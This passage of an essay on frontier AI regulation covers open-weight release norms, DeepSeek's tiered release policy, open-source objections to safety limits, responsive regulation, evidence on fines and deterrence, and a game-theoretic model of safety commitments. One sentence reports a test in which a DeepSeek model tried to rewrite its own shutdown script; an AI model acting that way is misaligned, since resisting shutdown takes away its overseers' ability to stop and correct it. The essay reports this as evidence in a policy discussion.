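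OpenAI could not make anyone else wait. That summer Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had built a copy of the full model and would publish it. After talking with people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided not to, because he had come to think that publishing would weaken a norm of caution that might matter for more dangerous models later. In August two researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy, arguing that others could easily make one too.

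Leahy's decision is about the best example in AI of what the theory predicts. He had publicly disagreed with the limit and faced no penalty, and he changed his mind after people listened to his objections and answered them. But he seems to have been persuaded that the norm was useful, rather than deferring to whoever set it. The Brown researchers knew OpenAI's reasons and weren't persuaded. With open models, a single developer who disagrees can put the weights online for everyone.

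By 2026, open release had become routine for models far more capable than GPT-2. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* lists recent releases by several Chinese companies and by Meta, which plans to publish the weights of its flagship model too. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and "security and controllability", and thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance them. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, perhaps by barring public release.

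On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy on when it will release weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the company will compare each new model with its rivals in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| Tier in a given area | How the model compares | Condition for releasing the weights |
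|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open model, but behind the leading closed ones | Risk analysis, mitigation, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with the leading closed models or ahead of them | Committee approval, and analysis showing a safety margin below critical thresholds |

DeepSeek also promises to test every model without the filters that protect its online service, since those filters don't come with the weights. In a test the safety organisation Concordia AI published about a week before the policy, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them.

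The tiers depend on what competitors have already released. If another company publishes a more dangerous model, DeepSeek can publish an equivalent under easier conditions. This makes some sense because a second copy of a capability adds less risk than the first. But if every developer did the same, each release would ease the conditions for the next one.

It is unclear whether DeepSeek sincerely fears misuse or wants to show Beijing that it doesn't need stricter rules. For a large company in China, *p* isn't close to zero, whatever it may be for a hobbyist who modifies its models. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the ethics committee consists of staff from teams such as management, legal and product, with outside experts invited when necessary. Liu adds that it is not yet known whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

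### What the community objects to

Modified models without safeguards circulate widely, and many of their users don't think they are doing anything wrong. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for people who run models on their own computers. Members compared a model with safety filters to "a dull knife that can't cut" and wanted to set their own standards. The study covers the most commented-on posts from March 2023 to January 2025, so it may overrepresent the most argumentative members.

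This attitude rests on an older principle, the freedom to run software for any purpose, which McDuff and colleagues acknowledge the open-source movement values. A licence that forbids some purposes contradicts it. On this view a safety limit is illegitimate no matter who sets it or how fairly, so procedural justice can do little to make it seem legitimate. The usual reply is that a user's freedom doesn't extend to harming other people, and that the criminal law already limits what anyone may do with ordinary software. That justifies punishing misuse more easily than withholding a model from everyone, so the dispute is over how likely and how serious the misuse would be.

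Members of the forum thought misuse was neither likely nor serious enough to justify restrictions. They argued that bad actors will exist whether or not models are available, and that restrictions would push people towards less trustworthy sources. The first argument is weak, because a barrier that stops some bad actors is useful even if it doesn't stop them all. The second is stronger where equivalent models are already available. But these discussions ended before 2026, when companies began rating their own models in the highest categories of cyber risk, so even if the members were right about the models of 2024, their view may not hold for those they download next year.

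Many also suspected that "safety" was a way for large companies to shut out competition, and pointed to the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, since a developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers. Yet OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed that bill, which is surprising if it would have helped them. Meta's opposition is less surprising because it released open models itself. The suspicion is more reasonable about paperwork, which a large company can handle much more easily than a volunteer can. The AI Act's exemptions partly address this. Mozilla's *The EU’s AI Act at One Year* supports duties for the largest developers so that they can't pass all the work down to smaller ones.

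The complaint about having no say in the rules is partly true. In Europe, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a joint proposal with GitHub, Hugging Face and others, asked lawmakers for proportionate requirements that recognised open-source development, and the final Act includes exemptions. In China, Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that a national AI safety framework lists Alibaba and Huawei in its acknowledgments. But these organisations have policy staff, and someone who modifies models in their spare time will probably never hear that a consultation is open. The Vietnamese trial invited factories individually, but nobody seems to have done the same for open-source developers, although Hugging Face could reach a great many of them with one message.

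## Do penalties support legitimacy or undermine it?

An AI regulator can treat companies fairly and still punish them, and hardly anyone argues for relying on fairness or penalties alone. But in the inequality *g* < *pf* + *d*, a new fine raises *f* and may also change *d*, the value of every other reason to comply. Executives may feel less bound by the rule if they come to see the fine as a fee or an insult, or more willing to follow it if they had worried that their rivals would cheat.

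### From a phone call to a suspension

The best-known scheme for combining fairness and penalties is responsive regulation, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out in a 1992 book. They picture a regulator's options as a pyramid, with mild measures at the base and severe ones at the top. Suppose an AI company releases a model without publishing a risk assessment that the law requires. The regulator would take these steps in order, stopping as soon as the company complied:

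1. Persuade: officials explain why the rule exists, ask what went wrong and listen to the answer.
2. Warn: they send a formal letter with a deadline and say what will happen if the company misses it.
3. Fine: they impose a penalty, and a larger one if the company still does nothing.
4. Suspend: they stop the company from selling the model until it publishes the assessment.

A company that starts to cooperate moves back down the enforcement pyramid. Most cases should end at the base, but Ayres and Braithwaite think persuasion works there partly because everybody knows about the penalties at the top. They call this approach the "benign big gun".

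The first step gives the company a hearing, and Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* considers listening more fundamental than the pyramid. A company that has heard the reasons for a rule and ignored a warning will also find it harder to call a later fine arbitrary. *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (Valerie Braithwaite, 2007) argues that a legitimate tax authority can usually get compliance without using the coercion at the top of its pyramid.

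The evidence for responsive regulation is mixed. Van der Heijden (2020), in *Responsive regulation in practice*, started with 1,012 articles and found only 30 based on direct observation of how well it worked, covering 24 separate cases. Responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in eight cases and worse in six. In the other ten, it made no difference or the result depended on how officials carried it out. Researchers quantified the improvement in only half of the successes.

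John Braithwaite also cites *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis of 58 studies of corporate crime. Of the single types of measure, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and even this result was inconsistent. Laws and punitive sanctions had no significant effect by themselves. This is some support for using more than punishment, but it doesn't show that regulators should start gently. Van der Heijden reports that firms in the Chinese province of Jiangsu saved substantially more energy when officials enforced new energy-efficiency rules strictly at first and relaxed once they knew which firms were willing to comply.

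A gentle approach also has to be one that companies understand. Van der Heijden's blog summary *Responsive regulation (4)* (Regulatory Frontlines, 2020) warns that companies unfamiliar with the rules may see each step up the enforcement pyramid as bullying, and that where the rule of law is weak, companies may think they can manipulate a friendly regulator.

California's SB 53 resembles what Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation, in which a company writes its own rules, the state approves them, and the state enforces them if the company doesn't. But SB 53 doesn't require the state's approval. It also provides for fines but not for suspending a model, so it lacks the severe penalties at the top of their enforcement pyramid. The EU's AI Act comes closer to having them, since the Commission can restrict a model's sale. Starting with persuasion, at the base of the pyramid, would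 still be a mistake when a company is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, because no later step could undo the release.

### Late parents in Haifa

The most famous evidence that a penalty can backfire comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (less than $3) per child for parents who were ten or more minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

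| Period | Late arrivals per centre per week, six centres with the fine | Late arrivals per centre per week, four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8 | 10 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16 | 9 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 19 | 8 |

Lateness doubled after the centres introduced the fine and stayed high after they removed it. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. One is that parents had felt they shouldn't take advantage of a teacher's kindness, but once there was a fine, they saw her extra time as a service they could buy. Economists call this crowding out, because a payment displaces a moral motive. The other explanation doesn't depend on moral motives. The contract had not said what would happen to parents who were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. They learned from the fine that the worst penalty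 was 10 shekels.

The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications for AI. If the first is right, even a fairly large fine could weaken a company's sense of duty. If the second is right, the danger is in announcing a low maximum penalty, regardless of what anyone thinks of the regulator.

In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment in ten centres and got a similar result. This time they had data on each family, and lateness rose most among those who had often been late already. If those parents started with the weakest sense of duty, they had less of it to crowd out, which slightly favours the second explanation. But they may also have had the most to gain from an extra half-hour.

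Neither experiment shows that fines fail in general. The fine was tiny, the offence was minor, and Gneezy and Rustichini themselves say that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. A frontier company also has lawyers who work out what a breach would cost before anyone imposes a fine, so it would learn less from being fined than the parents did.

Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, got the opposite result with a different kind of fine. It began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had put parents on the working group that designed the fine, and it justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff rather than by the cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child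 as a last resort.

Deschamps and Pénin credit all of these features. Consulting parents and giving them reasons may well have protected their sense of duty, but the threat of exclusion could have reduced lateness on its own. The town introduced all the features at once and had no comparison group, so the drop in lateness shows only that a fine can work alongside fair procedure.

### Punishment that people resent

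A penalty can also make people angry. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman argued in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance* (1993) that punishment may reduce later offending, increase it or do nothing, depending on the offender, the offence and the setting. He called the increase defiance, and thought it more likely when people believe the punishment is unfair, have weak ties to the community that punishes them, and react to the shame with rage.

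Sherman had individual offenders in mind. A company can't feel shame, though its founders can, and frontier companies have strong ties to the governments that regulate them and buy from them. But something like defiance does occur in regulation. Van der Heijden cites research on the Dutch food safety authority in which businesses thought inspectors were harsher than the inspectors meant to be. Harsh treatment can make businesses that already distrust a regulator distrust it more, which leads to harsher treatment.

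An AI company that defied a regulator would probably do so by cooperating as little as possible. California accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation, but the state had not yet punished OpenAI, and a company that respected the attorney general might act the same way on its lawyers' advice. Defiance would be easier to identify if a company that had been open with a regulator became secretive after a fine it considered unjust.

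### Seeing cheats get caught

Penalties may have a different effect on companies that already want to comply. Chester Bowles, who ran price controls in the United States during the Second World War, thought that 20% of people would obey any regulation, 5% would try to evade it, and the remaining 75% would go along with it as long as the 5% got caught. The percentages were only his impression, but they illustrate how many people's sense of duty depends on what others get away with.

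Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, studied how American firms react when the authorities punish someone else. They chose eight serious pollution cases that the EPA had publicised in 2000, with penalties ranging from community service to $9 million in civil fines and 41 months in prison. They telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 facilities in the same industries and regions.

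The survey gave little support to the idea that firms calculate their odds of punishment and become more careful when news of a penalty makes those odds seem higher. Only 42% of respondents recognised the case from their own industry, although 89% could recall at least one fine against another company. Most of those who guessed the size of the fine in their industry's case were too low by a factor of about ten. Respondents who thought detection and a fine were more likely were no more likely than others to have acted on news of a penalty.

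Yet 63% said they had at some time taken action after hearing about a penalty against another firm. Most often they reviewed their existing programme, but about a third had installed new equipment. Thornton and colleagues conclude that most of these firms already meant to comply. Penalties against others reminded them to check that their own staff were following the rules, and reassured them that they weren't foolish to spend money on compliance while others cheated.

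The evidence that penalties remind firms to comply is better than the evidence that they reassure compliant firms. Thornton and colleagues inferred the reassurance from respondents' disapproving tone and from the 85% who thought the penalty in their industry's case was reasonable. But people can approve of punishing polluters without having worried that polluters would undercut them. All the answers were also self-reported, and firms that had acted years earlier may have been more worried about penalties then than when the researchers called.

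Reassurance should matter more to AI companies than to electroplaters in Colorado, because a frontier company that waits can lose customers to one that doesn't. But it only works if companies can see enforcement. When California's attorney general would not say whether he was investigating OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, competitors learned nothing about the consequences of a breach.

The American firms had lived with serious environmental enforcement for more than 25 years. Thornton and colleagues caution that penalties against other firms may matter more when a regulatory programme is new, as AI regulation is. For a companion study, *Motivating Management*, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2005) interviewed managers in electroplating and chemicals. Years of steady inspection and enforcement influenced these managers far more than any particular penalty, and every kind of deterrence worried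 small and medium-sized firms much more than large ones. Frontier AI companies lack that long experience of enforcement, and most are not small enough for a fine to frighten them.

### What a fine adds to a $20 million decision

In a made-up example, a safety rule would delay a company's launch by a month, at a cost of $20 million. Under a law like SB 53, the company risks a $1 million fine and puts its chance of paying at 30%. The expected fine is $300,000, far less than the cost of the delay, so the company would need another motive to comply. Under a law like the EU's AI Act, it risks a fine of 3% of its $30 billion turnover but puts the chance at only 5%. The expected fine is then $45 million, which is more than the delay would cost.

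| | $1 million maximum | 3% of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fine | $1 million | $900 million |
| Chance of paying it | 30% | 5% |
| Expected penalty | $0.3 million | $45 million |
| Cost of delay that other motives must cover | $19.7 million | None |
| Chance at which the fine alone would deter | None, even at 100% | Just over 2% |

With the smaller fine, the company would wait only if reputation, liability to people the model harms, and a sense of duty were together worth $19.7 million to it. Better enforcement would barely lower that amount, since even certain punishment would leave it at $19 million. With the larger fine, the company waits even if its executives despise the regulator.

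This calculation leaves out several possibilities. Regulators might rarely impose the maximum fine, and if European fines averaged a tenth of it, the expected penalty would be $4.5 million, which would no longer deter the company. One launch might involve several violations, each with its own fine. A court might order the company to change how it operates, as California has asked in its suit against OpenAI, or the Commission might restrict sales of the model. Either could cost the company more than a fine.

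Multiplying the chance of a penalty by its size also assumes that a company cares equally about both. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* found that American environmental managers were equally sensitive to the two when responding to hypothetical scenarios. But Tyler's review of deterrence research for the consultancy NSI (2024) ranks certainty as the most important factor in deterrence, followed by speed and then severity. If he is right, an unlikely $900 million fine that arrives three years after the launch will deter less than that calculation implies.

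The $20 million figure applies only if competitors also wait. If the company expects a rival to launch first, the delay could cost it more than $45 million, in which case even the larger fine would not persuade it to wait. Whether the fine works could therefore depend on reassuring the company that the regulator will also penalise the rival.

Crowding out would have the opposite effect. Suppose that without a fine the executives would give up as much as $25 million rather than break the rule, so they would wait. If a $1 million fine leads them to treat a breach as an ordinary business expense, and *d* falls to $15 million, then *d* and the expected fine total $15.3 million, and they launch. Nobody knows whether executives react this way, but the smaller the fine, the smaller the drop in *d* needed to outweigh its deterrent effect.

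### A race between companies that can promise

Consent can also be combined with punishment by penalising only companies that break a promise. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model this mathematically in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, where pairs of developers race to build a valuable AI system. In each round, a developer plays safe or unsafe. Playing safe costs *c* and moves the developer forward at speed 1. Playing unsafe costs nothing and moves it forward at a faster speed, *s*. They share a small market benefit *b* each round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to complete *W* steps wins a large prize *B*, which they split if they tie. With probability *r*, however, a disaster wipes out everything an unsafe developer has gained.

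For two developers who always play safe, the average payoff per round is

*B*/(2*W*) + *b*/2 − *c*.

An unsafe developer racing a safe one gets

(1 − *r*) × (*sB*/*W* + *sb*/(*s* + 1)).

Han and colleagues mostly set *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5, *W* = 100 and *B* = 10,000. If the risk of disaster is 60%, a developer's average payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
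| Developer plays safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer plays unsafe | 61 | 31 |

Both developers would be better off if both played safe, but each does better by playing unsafe whatever the other does. With these numbers, safety is best for the group but unlikely to prevail when the risk is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers come to play safe without any rule, and below it, the group earns more by taking the risk.

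One remedy is to punish every developer who acts unsafely. In the model, the rival or an outside institution does this by slowing the offender's development. If punishment is effective and places little burden on the punisher, it suppresses risk-taking even when the risk is below 33%, where developers would have gained from taking it. If punishment is less effective, too many developers remain unsafe at intermediate risks.

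Han and colleagues then let the two developers agree beforehand to play safe. Only developers who agree and then cheat are punished, so those who refuse to agree can take risks freely. In a simulated population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing best, this arrangement did better than unconditional punishment. Developers who openly took risks prevailed when the risk was low. At intermediate risks, the most successful developers kept their agreements, punished cheats, and played unsafe against anyone who refused to agree. Refusing therefore left developers worse off, because they lost the chance to race against a safe rival.

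This theoretical result isn't evidence about real companies. It relies on strong assumptions that the developers are identical, that cheating is always noticed, and that every promise means the same thing. Real safety frameworks differ, and companies have rewritten theirs when they became inconvenient. The model shows that a chance to opt in can be useful even among developers who care only about winning. Because these developers have no sense of duty, it can't show that people respect rules they have chosen.

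The model's most doubtful assumption is that in a disaster the unsafe developer loses its winnings but nobody outside the race is harmed. That is why taking a 30% chance of disaster can count as socially desirable. If a disaster also harmed the public, far fewer risks would be worth taking, and the case against punishing all unsafe developers would be much weaker.

### Where fairness can replace a penalty

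Fair procedure has the best chance of replacing penalties when a rule takes little effort to follow and breaches are hard to detect. An inspector can't tell, for example, whether an engineer has described a model's failures carefully. The threat of a fine does little here because the chance of detection, *p*, is close to zero, but the extra care may take only an afternoon, so a modest sense of duty could be enough. The regulator should probably explain the rule, answer objections and do without a token fine. The same applies to open-source developers it could never inspect.

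When complying with a rule costs tens of millions of dollars, fairness can supplement a penalty but not replace it. Studies of individuals find that legitimacy has at most a modest effect on behaviour, and nothing in the research on companies suggests that it is worth $19.7 million to a frontier developer. A large fine can secure most of the compliance if breaches are visible. A fair hearing then helps by settling what the rule means before a launch and by giving the company less reason to resent a penalty.

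Some breaches are profitable and easy to hide, such as ignoring an internal test result that would require the company to stop training. Neither a fair regulator nor a large fine is likely to be enough to prevent these, so the regulator first has to make them easier to detect. *Stimulating Regulatory Compliance and Ethical Behavior of Organizations* (Ishwardat, van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 35 studies and found that inspections were more effective than sanctions, which had mixed results. The review was not systematic, and almost all the studies came from Western countries, but the Danish tax experiment also found that people cheat mainly on income that nobody else reports to the tax authority.

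The order in which a new regulator takes these steps may matter too. If it only uses persuasion in its first years, careful companies may conclude that their rivals are breaking the rules without being penalised. It could instead consult on the rules, say in advance how it will respond to violations, and then publicly penalise the first clear and serious breach, giving its reasons and allowing an appeal.
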